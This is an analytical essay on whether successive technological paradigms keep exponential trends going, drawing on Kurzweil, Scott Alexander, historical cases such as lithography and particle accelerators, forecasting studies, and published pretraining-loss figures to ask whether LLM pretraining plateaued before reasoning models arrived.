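Kurzweil backs his reasons with a small mathematical model. Let $V$ be computing power per unit of cost and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

$$V = C_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = C_2 V$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $dW/dt = C_1 C_2 W$, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then lets spending on computing, $N$, grow exponentially as well, so that $dW/dt = C_2 N V$. The growth rate of $W$ is then $C_1 C_2 N$, which itself grows exponentially, and he calls this "double exponential" growth.

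(His algebra goes wrong at the last step. The solution he prints, $V = C_a\,(C_b^{\,C_c t})^{C_d t}$, simplifies to $C_a\,C_b^{\,C_c C_d t^2}$, whose growth rate rises only linearly. The curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential, with a doubling time that falls from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000.)

The more serious problem is that the model contains no paradigms and no ceilings. Because $C_1$ is constant, an extra unit of knowledge always adds the same amount of computing power, but when a paradigm levels off, each extra unit adds less. The model therefore assumes that a successor always arrives in time, which it was supposed to help explain.

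Kurzweil considers a more modest explanation. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, had described Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals. If every chip company plans for the same improvement by the same date, that could keep progress regular. Kurzweil thinks there is a deeper cause, because the exponential began decades before the integrated circuit. This is a fair reply about the long trend, but by his own figures that trend was not steady, so shared targets may still explain why progress was so regular while the chip industry had them.

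### From computers to AI methods

Kurzweil's five paradigms are kinds of hardware. In the AI version, the paradigms are ways of turning computing power into capability, and the descriptive claim has become common in the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made it in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that developers occasionally change what they are scaling or add a new type of scaling, as they did in 2024 when they added RL for reasoning to pretraining. He also thought companies were still early on the new curve and could make large gains quickly. He described one succession and forecast gains from the paradigm already under way, but he did not promise another paradigm after it.

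At about the same time, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, was describing three "scaling laws", meaning regular improvements from using more computing power in pretraining, in the training that follows it, and in inference. Huang was again describing methods that already existed, and Nvidia sells more chips if all three laws continue to hold.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had reached a similar forecast while relying little on new paradigms. In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, he extended the trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and added gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it room to work through a problem step by step. Three months later OpenAI released o1, which works this way. Aschenbrenner had already counted this kind of change as part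 of the existing trend, though others call it a new paradigm.

Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* attributes an even simpler view to the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that the same kind of model will keep getting better as it gets bigger, until AI begins to improve itself. This journalist's summary leaves out the changes in method that Amodei describes. The article objects that every real exponential eventually meets a limit, and says optimists expect AI to be different because it will help to build its successors. Kurzweil's first reason was also that each generation of tools helps to make the next, but now the tools might do some of the inventing.

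### Alexander's two essays

Scott Alexander gives the fullest recent statement of the predictive claim in two essays from May 2026. The first, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, responds to the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Alexander agrees with the slogan but argues that it can't be used to predict when the bend will come, and that people tend to expect it at the moment they happen to be looking. UN demographers repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power, but both trends continued.

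These examples show that "it must flatten eventually" is a poor reason to predict flattening now. But Alexander picked them because they were embarrassing, so they don't show that predictions of flattening are generally poor. One could just as easily list trends that people extended for too long.

He also accepts that someone who understood the process well enough could forecast its end, as a good engineer and a good economist might have done for the air speed record. He thinks this knowledge is patchy for AI. Researchers keep finding new ways to generate data when existing data run short, and nobody knows how long they can continue. So he thinks sceptics should either offer a model of what will stop AI progress or accept a default forecast, which he takes from Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

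The second essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, is aimed at people who think that large language models (LLMs) can never reach human-level general intelligence and conclude that it must be far away. Astral Codex Ten replies with an argument that has roughly these steps:

1. In the past, new paradigms allowed scaling to continue after an old one had stopped turning scale into results efficiently.
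2. LLMs still turn scale into results, so the leading companies have no reason to risk a new paradigm yet.
3. If scaling stalls, the companies will spend a few months testing the proposals they already have.
4. One of the proposals will work, and "scaling will continue from wherever it left off".

It follows that the best forecast is an extrapolation of current progress, whether or not LLMs have a ceiling. Alexander expects the new method to scale up quickly because the computing power will already exist. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but he says most of that time was spent scaling up, which would not have to be repeated.

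The second step makes sense as a description of incentives, but it doesn't show that any of the untested proposals works. The third step also has some merit, because an AI company can try out a new training method much faster than an eighteenth-century metalworker could try out a new kind of steel. But a method that works in a small experiment may not work at full size. Hetman reproduces a scale that separates a laboratory demonstration from a full-scale prototype, and a prototype from first operational use. An AI company's unused proposal has probably reached the laboratory demonstration stage at most.

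Ayres gives a more basic reason for doubt. He criticises economic models in which the chance of an innovation depends mostly on how much firms spend on research, because progress would then be much smoother than it has been. Opportunities vary enormously from one period to another. If AI reaches a barrier when the necessary knowledge is missing, searching more urgently might only produce more failed experiments. Alexander's own numbers are compatible with such a delay. Elsewhere in the same essay, he uses Lindy's law to estimate that a paradigm as revolutionary as the transformer is about nine years away, much longer than a few months.

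The fourth step depends on what kind of paradigm comes next. Reasoning models started at the level pretraining had reached because developers trained them on top of pretrained models. Any method that improves an existing model has this advantage. A method that replaces LLMs could use the same data centres, and perhaps the same data, but it could not build on the trained models and would have to catch up with them before it could advance AI further. Alexander is right that existing hardware would speed this up. But his list of landmark discoveries has a separate 2022 entry for chatbots and the use of human ratings to train them. At least some of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT was therefore spent finding another method, and more hardware would not necessarily have shortened that search.

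### Who needs a new paradigm?

Some people who expect fast AI progress don't rely on new paradigms replacing old ones. The company leaders in Axios's account need only the present kind of model to keep improving, at least until AI can take over the research. If LLMs levelled off well before then, their forecast would fail, but Kurzweil's would not, because he expects every paradigm to level off and relies on the next one to continue the progress.

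Alexander thinks LLMs may well reach general intelligence, and he brings in a successor paradigm only in case they don't. A plateau in LLM scaling would therefore not count against his position by itself, but one that lasted several years while companies tried one alternative after another would.

One can also think a new paradigm is necessary without expecting it to arrive on schedule. Astral Codex Ten names the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as prominent sceptics. As Alexander reports their views, LeCun thinks the first general AI may still use deep learning but will not be an LLM, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Both accept that something must succeed the LLM, but they disagree with Alexander about how much of the present technology will survive the change. The less of it survives, the harder it is for progress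 to continue from the level it had reached.

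## How often have new technologies kept a trend going in other fields?

Kurzweil's evidence came from computing, where new kinds of machine replaced old ones several times and performance kept climbing. In other fields, a new technology took over once or twice and then progress stopped. A fair test needs to include both kinds of case and preferably use studies that cover many technologies.

### Computing

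The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical calculator that went into service in 1944, did about three additions a second. ENIAC, which ran on vacuum tubes and was ready at the end of 1945, did 5,000. IBM's transistor-based 7090 did about 229,000 in 1959. The change to tubes raised speed more than a thousandfold in under two years. Over the next 14 years, which included the change to transistors, speed rose by a factor of 46. ENIAC cost more than the Mark I, but far less than a thousand times as much.

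That first succession started a faster trend instead of continuing the old one. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus similarly found a major break in the trend around the Second World War.

The best-known example is integrated circuits. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, extrapolated from a handful of data points and predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years, a thousandfold increase to about 64,000. In 1975 he changed the forecast to doubling every two years. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* describes what followed as a 50-year winning streak, but people have quoted the law with different doubling times. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, point out that doubling every year multiplies performance by more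 than 1,000 in a decade, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by 100. The law is much easier to confirm in hindsight if either rate counts.

The trend did stop for clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971 and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, a pace at which doubling takes about 27 years. Heat prevented faster progress. Engineers had kept power under control by lowering the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, but by the mid-2000s they could not lower it much further without too much current leaking away.

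Chip companies turned instead to parallel computing. They put several processors on one chip, and graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once, became the main hardware for AI. After this succession, computing power kept growing exponentially, but more slowly. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the computing speed a dollar buys in a GPU had doubled about every 2.5 years since 2006. In 2001, Kurzweil had put the doubling time for computers in general at one year. Over 15 years, doubling every year gives about a 33,000-fold increase, while doubling every 2.5 years gives a 64-fold increase. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but that is unlikely to explain a 500-fold gap.

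Computing supports the argument if the claim is only that some exponential will continue. But the predictive claim also requires the old rate to continue, and parallel computing did not keep up that rate.

Kurzweil's sixth paradigm, three-dimensional molecular computing, arrived only in part. Intel began selling chips with upright, fin-shaped transistors in the early 2010s, and manufacturers now build flash memory in hundreds of layers. These circuits are three-dimensional but made of silicon, and engineers developed them by extending the fifth paradigm.

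### Optical lithography and the limit that moved

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, a process called optical lithography. *Limits of Lithography* (2001) attributes roughly half of the fall in chips' cost per function to improvements in lithography. Experts have predicted the end of optical lithography many times. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) compares those predictions with what happened.

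The predictions rested on two formulas:

$$\text{resolution} = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}, \qquad \text{depth of focus} = k_2\,\frac{\lambda}{NA^2}$$

Resolution is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print, so a smaller value is better. $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, and $NA$, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens. The constant $k_1$ depends on factors such as the coating, and $k_2$ is 0.5. Depth of focus is how far the chip's surface can be out of place before the image blurs.

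In the late 1970s experts took $k_1$ to be 1, and chipmakers wanted the depth of focus, $k_2\lambda/NA^2$, to be three times the resolution, $k_1\lambda/NA$. That requires $NA = k_2/(3k_1)$, or about 0.167. The shortest practical wavelength seemed to be 0.24 micrometres, which put the resolution limit at 0.24/0.167, or 1.44 micrometres.

The physics was right, but the other numbers changed. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus only as large as the resolution, which allowed an $NA$ of 0.5, and Nikon and Canon worked out how to make the larger lenses. The change in $NA$ alone lowers the limit to 0.48 micrometres. Better coatings and process control then reduced $k_1$ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. The laboratory value gives a limit of 0.24 micrometres, a sixfold improvement at the same wavelength.

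By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years, but they were wrong again. Griff Resor, writing in a semiconductor trade magazine, recalls a later industry roadmap in which optical lithography would end before features reached 0.1 micrometres, and says that it "didn't last long". Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 0.0135 micrometres, entered mass production in 2019, more than 40 years after the first confident predictions.

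This history supports extrapolating trends, because it shows how an expert can mistake current practice for a law of nature. It gives less support to the idea that new paradigms keep a trend going, because progress continued through the old paradigm. Anyone who had counted on the next one would have backed X-rays or electron beams, and IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Henderson also notes that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, optical lithography would have seemed to reach its limits predictably.

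Other technologies have had late improvements too. Home iceboxes improved dramatically when electric refrigerators appeared, and better gas lighting nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company. In disk drives, according to Henderson's summary of Clayton Christensen's research, components often improved far more than firms expected. Some firms brought about the limits they predicted by moving their money to a competing technology. Researchers picked all these cases for being surprising, so the cases show that experts can predict limits that are much too low, but not how often they do.

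### Three trends that ended

The record also includes trends that ran through at least one change of technology and then slowed sharply or stopped.

| Measure | Period of fast progress | Doubling time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air speed record | 1945–1965: 976 to 3,331 km/h | 11 years | 3,530 km/h in 1976, no increase since |
| Energy of an accelerator beam | 1932–1959: under 1 million to 28 billion electronvolts | Under 2 years | 6.8 trillion electronvolts in 2022, a doubling time of 8 years |
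| Nails per unit of real spending | Late 1700s to mid-1900s: tenfold | 45 to 50 years | Real price has risen |

The official air speed record contains a single change of engine type, from propellers to jets. Every plane to hold the record since 1945 has had turbojets, including the current holder, the Lockheed SR-71 spy plane. Astral Codex Ten, not quite accurately, attributes the last stage of the record to ramjets, engines that use their own forward speed to compress the incoming air. The label may come from the SR-71's J58 engines, which worked partly like ramjets at top speed because much of the air bypassed the engine's core and went straight to the afterburner.

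The rocket-powered X-15 reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, before the last speed record was set, but it didn't qualify for the record because it was launched in mid-air from a bomber. Heat made further progress expensive (the SR-71 was mostly titanium because aluminium would have become too weak), and satellites could photograph enemy territory without outrunning missiles. So although a faster successor had already been demonstrated, it didn't continue the trend, because hardly anyone needed it.

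The growth in particle accelerator energies stopped for a different reason, which was cost. Physicists track the highest energies reached over time on the Livingston plot. *The socio–economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators’ technology* (Florio, Bastianin and Castelnovo, 2018) attributes the rise mainly to a succession of new technologies rather than to improvements in existing machines. But a more energetic beam needs stronger magnets or a larger ring, and the rings became enormously expensive. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider when its tunnel was already partly dug. Its beams would have been about three times as energetic as today's record.

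How much this trend slowed depends on the measure. The table uses the energy of a single beam. Many versions of the Livingston plot instead list colliders, which smash two beams together, at the energy one beam would need to produce equivalent collisions with a stationary target. For the Large Hadron Collider, this is about 99,000 trillion electronvolts instead of 6.8 trillion. Using that measure shortens the doubling time since 1959 from 8 years to 3. Price's condition about changing definitions applies here even though both measures are energies.

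One possible successor, plasma wakefield acceleration, is in development. It uses a wave in an electrically charged gas to push the particles, which could make machines much smaller and cheaper. Florio and colleagues say it is uncertain when this or any rival method will be available. Yet they also call a breakthrough likely at this stage because nothing else could prevent the industry from levelling off, but an industry's need for a breakthrough is not evidence that it will get one. They also judge the industry's maturity by the number of accelerators in the world, about 42,200 in 2014, of which only 3% were for basic research. Hospitals and factories bought most of the rest, and they rarely need record energies.

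In nail-making, machines that cut nails from iron plate replaced blacksmiths, and machines that made nails from wire later replaced the cutting machines. Daniel Sichel's *The Price of Nails since 1695* (2022) finds that the price of nails fell about tenfold relative to other consumer prices before it began to rise in the middle of the twentieth century, partly because materials became more expensive. Nails made up 0.4% of the US economy in 1810 and a negligible share now. Halving the cost of making them today would save customers very little, so there isn't much reason to look for a third method.

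Ayres thought the typical barrier changed over time, from missing knowledge to weak materials and imprecise tools, and later to slow or unreliable manufacturing and information processing. The three cases add two economic barriers, cost and lack of demand. AI companies currently have plenty of demand, so nails and spy planes are weak comparisons. Particle accelerators are a closer comparison because, as in AI, each new step cost more than the last and depended on a few funders.

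### What happens across many technologies

Single cases can't show what is typical. Sood and colleagues collected data on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, monitors and car batteries. They recorded the best product on sale each year for each technology, which gave them 804 observations. They then set aside the last five years of data, fitted several kinds of curve to the earlier years and compared the curves' forecasts with what had happened.

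| Forecasting method | Median error (log scale) | Typical forecast off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Step and wait | 0.20 | 1.22 |

Assuming no progress gave better predictions than both the exponential and the S-curve. The best method, "step and wait", is the researchers' own. It assumes that a technology stays flat between jumps, and it predicts the size of the next jump and the wait before it from that technology's past and from the other technologies. When the researchers added information such as the number of competing technologies, the error of "step and wait" fell to 0.13 and the exponential's fell to 0.30, which was still worse than assuming no change.

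The no-change forecast does well because many products go years without improving. But it does badly for the technologies people most want to know about. LED lighting improved so much in the final five years that all eight methods with separate results in the study were off by a factor of three or more, on average.

As with stacked S-curves, the average step and the average wait together set each technology's growth rate. The steps here occur within a single technology, so they are smaller events than a change of paradigm, but they vary enormously:

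| Technology | Average step | Average wait | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 12% | 19.7 years | 124 years |
| Optical storage | 3.6-fold | 10.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Magnetic storage | 42% | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |
| Inkjet printing | 2.5-fold | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Wireless data | 6.2-fold | 2.7 years | 1.0 year |

For a trend to stay on course despite long waits, longer waits must bring larger steps. Across the 25 technologies, longer waits tended to come with smaller steps (a correlation of −0.32). When the researchers control for other factors, technologies with a history of long waits do tend to have larger steps, but not large enough to even out the growth rates.

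Two other results are relevant to AI. Technologies introduced more recently improved faster, as Kurzweil would expect, but they were also younger when the researchers measured them, and a young technology has more room to improve. When more technologies competed in a market, each improved in smaller steps with longer gaps between them, possibly because the same money and researchers were split among more technologies. This counts against the expectation that a wide search among rival methods will produce the next paradigm quickly, although AI companies have far more money to divide than the makers of printers and batteries did.

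New technologies also don't always overtake old ones once and for good. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets. They found long flat periods followed by sharp improvements instead of single S-curves, and rival technologies that overtook each other more than once or not at all. Liquid crystal displays first beat cathode-ray tubes on resolution in 1996, lost the lead, and regained it for good in 2001. Elsewhere, Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lighting stagnated, fell behind arc lamps, and regained the lead after almost 20 years. Ten flat years would have been good evidence for the mistaken conclusion that gas-discharge lighting was finished.

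J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond give a more encouraging result for extrapolation in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), based on the costs of 53 technologies. They treat cost as a random walk with drift. Each year its logarithm falls by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks are never undone. In the simplest version, if the shocks have a standard deviation of $K$ and the forecaster has $m$ years of data, the variance of the error $\tau$ years ahead is

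$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the estimated average rate. The second is larger when the forecast covers more years than the data. With shocks of 20% a year and ten years of data, a forecast for next year is typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and a forecast for ten years ahead by a factor of about 2.4. Farmer and Lafond tested a version with correlated shocks on past data, and the errors were about as large as it predicted. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress*, a chapter in a Santa Fe Institute volume, reviews a decade of work on such models.

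Extrapolation probably looks better here than in the step-and-wait study partly because costs can fall a little every year, while the best product on the market improves only when a company launches a better one. It may also look better because people are more likely to keep long cost records for technologies that are still improving. Farmer and Lafond's model doesn't include paradigms, so it shows that a steady average rate is often a good guide, but not that successions of paradigms keep the rate steady. If a technology levelled off for good, the model's forecast range would be too narrow.

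S-curves have done no better at forecasting research activity. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) used them to forecast the number of papers in various technical fields on the preprint server arXiv. The forecasts were mostly about as accurate as a simple statistical baseline, but for a few emerging fields, where a forecast would be most useful, their errors were around a hundred times larger. Paper counts are a poor substitute for measures of performance, so this is only weak evidence about technology itself.

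### Survivors and base rates

The physicist Theodore Modis, who has spent much of his career fitting S-curves, argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, so Kurzweil's long exponential must be the early part of one very large S-curve. Modis had already fitted such a curve to milestones in the history of life and technology and concluded that the pace of change was near its peak.

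Kurzweil can accept the first point. The disagreement is about how far away the overall ceiling is, and neither the fact that there must be one nor the milestones settle that. A list of great events always includes too few recent ones, because historians haven't yet decided which will matter, and that alone could make progress appear to slow. Hindsight can also have the opposite effect, as it may in Alexander's list of discoveries.

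A stronger objection to Kurzweil is that long exponential trends become famous because they lasted. Suppose 1,000 trends each have a 50% chance of being continued by a new technology whenever the current one levels off. After four rounds, about 62 will still be growing. Someone who studied only those 62 would see that a new technology arrived all four times and conclude that one always does, even though the chance of a fifth is still 50%.

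A good track record can still be informative, because technologies may differ. Suppose instead that half have a 90% chance of success each time and the other half have a 30% chance. A technology with four successes is then almost certainly in the first group, and its chance of a fifth is 89%, compared with an average of 60% at the start. Survivorship distorts the base rate calculated from famous examples, but a technology's own successions are still evidence about it. AI has had few successions so far, and computing's long record can't simply be added to AI's, because it belongs to a different technology.

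People also choose the measure after the fact. In 2000, clock speed and the number of transistors on a chip were both reasonable measures of progress in computers. Of the two, most people now chart only the number of transistors, which makes computing look like an unbroken success, while clock speed would make it look like a failure.

Any percentage would be a guess, because none of these studies provides the data for a base rate. Calculating one would require a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, a count of how often each levelled off, and a record of whether a successor restored the old growth rate within a fixed time. Further improvement after a flat period is common, sometimes from a new technology and sometimes from the old one. Examples of a return to the same growth rate are much harder to find. Chip density comes closest, but even its growth rate varied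 a good deal from wave to wave.

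## Did pretraining run out before reasoning models took over?

The shift to reasoning models in late 2024 is the main example supporting the descriptive claim for AI. Reasoning training became the main source of progress for a while, at least at OpenAI. But the shift counts as a succession only if pretraining was levelling off at the time, which looks doubtful given figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026.

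### Why people thought pretraining was finished

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, one of the best-known champions of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later, at the NeurIPS conference, he said that pretraining as we know it would "unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel.

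OpenAI released Orion, its largest model yet, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scored 37% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 87% for o3-mini, a small, cheap reasoning model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API less than five months after releasing it.

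GPT-4.5 was a big improvement over GPT-4o, and it looked like a failure mainly because o3-mini was already on sale. Its name also raised expectations too high. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, the company reserved a whole GPT number for a hundredfold increase in computing power. Half a number is then roughly a tenfold increase, too little to expect another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

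### What the loss figures show

Most tests can't settle the question because they score the finished model, which combines pretraining with everything that came after. Pretraining loss measures the first stage alone. Researchers give the pretrained model a text it hasn't seen and record the probability $p_i$ that it assigned to each fragment that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

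A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

AI companies rarely publish their models' loss figures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The table draws on two news reports, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) for the first two models and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) for the rest. The capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

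| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
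| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Anthropic internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies used different test texts, so only the changes within each company mean anything.

The loss of OpenAI's models fell by less than 1% in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The loss then began to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, with a bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast.

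The flat stretch probably reflects OpenAI building on much the same pretrained model, rather than a plateau in pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, presumably because OpenAI made o1 by training GPT-4o, or something very close to it, to reason. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet also have matching losses. When OpenAI did pretrain a much larger model in that period, GPT-4.5, the loss went down.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the later drop happened because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, about 0.04 a year, is a better guide than either of the two slopes.

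Anthropic's figures fit this explanation quite well, because its loss never stalled for as long as OpenAI's. It fell by 0.027 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.016 a year from then until Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November model. The last rate is somewhat inflated, because it compares a released model with an unreleased one. Anthropic's 40% slowdown, followed by a recovery, was much milder than OpenAI's plateau, which suggests that part of that plateau was OpenAI's own doing.

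Some of the pattern may also come from how it was measured. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, a concern raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into fragments. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so if the published figures don't correct for the change, GPT-4o was a better predictor than it appears and the plateau was partly an illusion. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the graph is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

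Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has provided evidence for a recovery. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, credited better pretraining as well as better post-training, the stage that includes RL. He said the gain over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the company had seen. Vinyals was praising his own company's product and didn't separate the effects of the two stages, but his statement is still some evidence that pretraining hadn't run out. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining still works, and that seems right for 2026.

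Anthropic's Mythos class is larger than its earlier Opus models, but size seems to explain only part of the company's recent progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted Anthropic's capability scores and thinks they fit a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. But 机器之心 also quotes Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, as writing that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around $2 \times 10^{25}$, so a model trained with ten times as much computing power would have used twice McCandlish's figure. Kaplan explains this by saying that better algorithms now contribute more than bigger training runs do. Pretraining started improving again partly because researchers improved the method, much as chipmakers kept getting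 finer features out of the same wavelength of light.

### Four meanings of saturation

People who said that pretraining had saturated could mean at least four things: that the data had run out, that extra computing power improved models too little, that nobody would pay for a larger training run, or that the same money was better spent elsewhere. The difference matters because a company can reverse a spending decision but can't find another source of data as large as the internet.

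The data limit Sutskever described in his talk is real, but it probably wasn't what held companies back in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that year that developers would use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. OpenAI and Anthropic later trained models that were much better at predicting text, without a new source of text as large as the internet, though they don't disclose how much of their training text came from other AI models.

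The quality of the text also matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the best public training recipe and the best public collection of text from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. So developers can get more out of the same internet text by filtering it better. But the largest run used only $10^{19}$ operations, a ten-millionth of $10^{26}$. Models that small train on only a tiny fraction of the available text, so the experiment can't show whether better filtering would make up for a shortage of text.

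Pretraining has had diminishing returns from the start. Kaplan et al. (2020) found that loss falls roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C is computing power. Ten times as much computing power therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and a further 11% reduction requires another tenfold increase. This was already true when GPT-3 impressed people. To show that something changed in 2024, we would need evidence that returns shrank faster than this rule predicts.

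OpenAI's figures contain a hint that pretraining did run out. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but by only 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If each of these half-steps in version number took about ten times the computing power, the returns were shrinking. Had they kept shrinking in the same proportion, the next gains would have been 0.014, 0.006, 0.003 and so on, and the loss would never have fallen below about 0.85. An analyst in early 2025 could have presented this as a measured floor, but GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761. The calculation rests on three rounded numbers and a naming convention, but its main fault is that it assumes OpenAI would keep using the same methods.

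Ge and colleagues prefer cost as the explanation, writing that gains from base models plateaued "due to the prohibitive cost of scaling". Their fitted curve puts the turning point in November 2024. GPT-4.5 is a good example of a model that few customers would pay to use, but it is weaker evidence about the cost of training, which OpenAI had already paid. If cost had been the barrier, we would also expect later progress to come from companies spending far more on each training run, but that isn't what happened for most of the 2026 Claude models.

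The remaining explanation, that the same money had a better use, has the most direct evidence. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o after an enormous pretraining run. The reasoning model o3 had practically the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points more. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training was still a small part of the total, so OpenAI could scale it up quickly. Scaling up post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments.

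Suppose RL takes 1% of a model's training budget. Ten times as much RL raises the total by 9%, while ten times as much pretraining raises it almost tenfold. A company with a fixed budget would choose RL even if pretraining were working as well as ever. This cost advantage doesn't last, because a second tenfold increase in RL nearly doubles the total and a third multiplies it by more than five. Epoch AI therefore expected pretraining to grow again and guessed that GPT-6 would use more computation than GPT-4.5.

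Companies had other inexpensive ways to improve models besides reasoning. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a Substack essay, points out that mid-2024 models such as GPT-4o were already four to eight times smaller than their predecessors and performed as well or better. It attributes this to cleaner data late in training and better tuning afterwards. Companies had therefore begun to shift spending away from making models larger before o1 appeared.

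So the evidence points mainly to reasoning models being a better use of the same money, while returns to pretraining diminished as they always had. OpenAI probably also had some trouble getting large training runs to work, which isn't saturation in any of the four senses.

### Did reasoning replace pretraining?

There are three possible relationships between the two methods. Reasoning could have replaced pretraining as a source of progress, it could multiply whatever pretraining provides, or it could depend on pretraining for how much it can add. The scores from the table suggest an experiment that would separate them:

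| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss about 0.90 | 127 (GPT-4o) | 149 (o3) |
| Pretraining loss about 0.88 | 137 (GPT-4.5) | ? |

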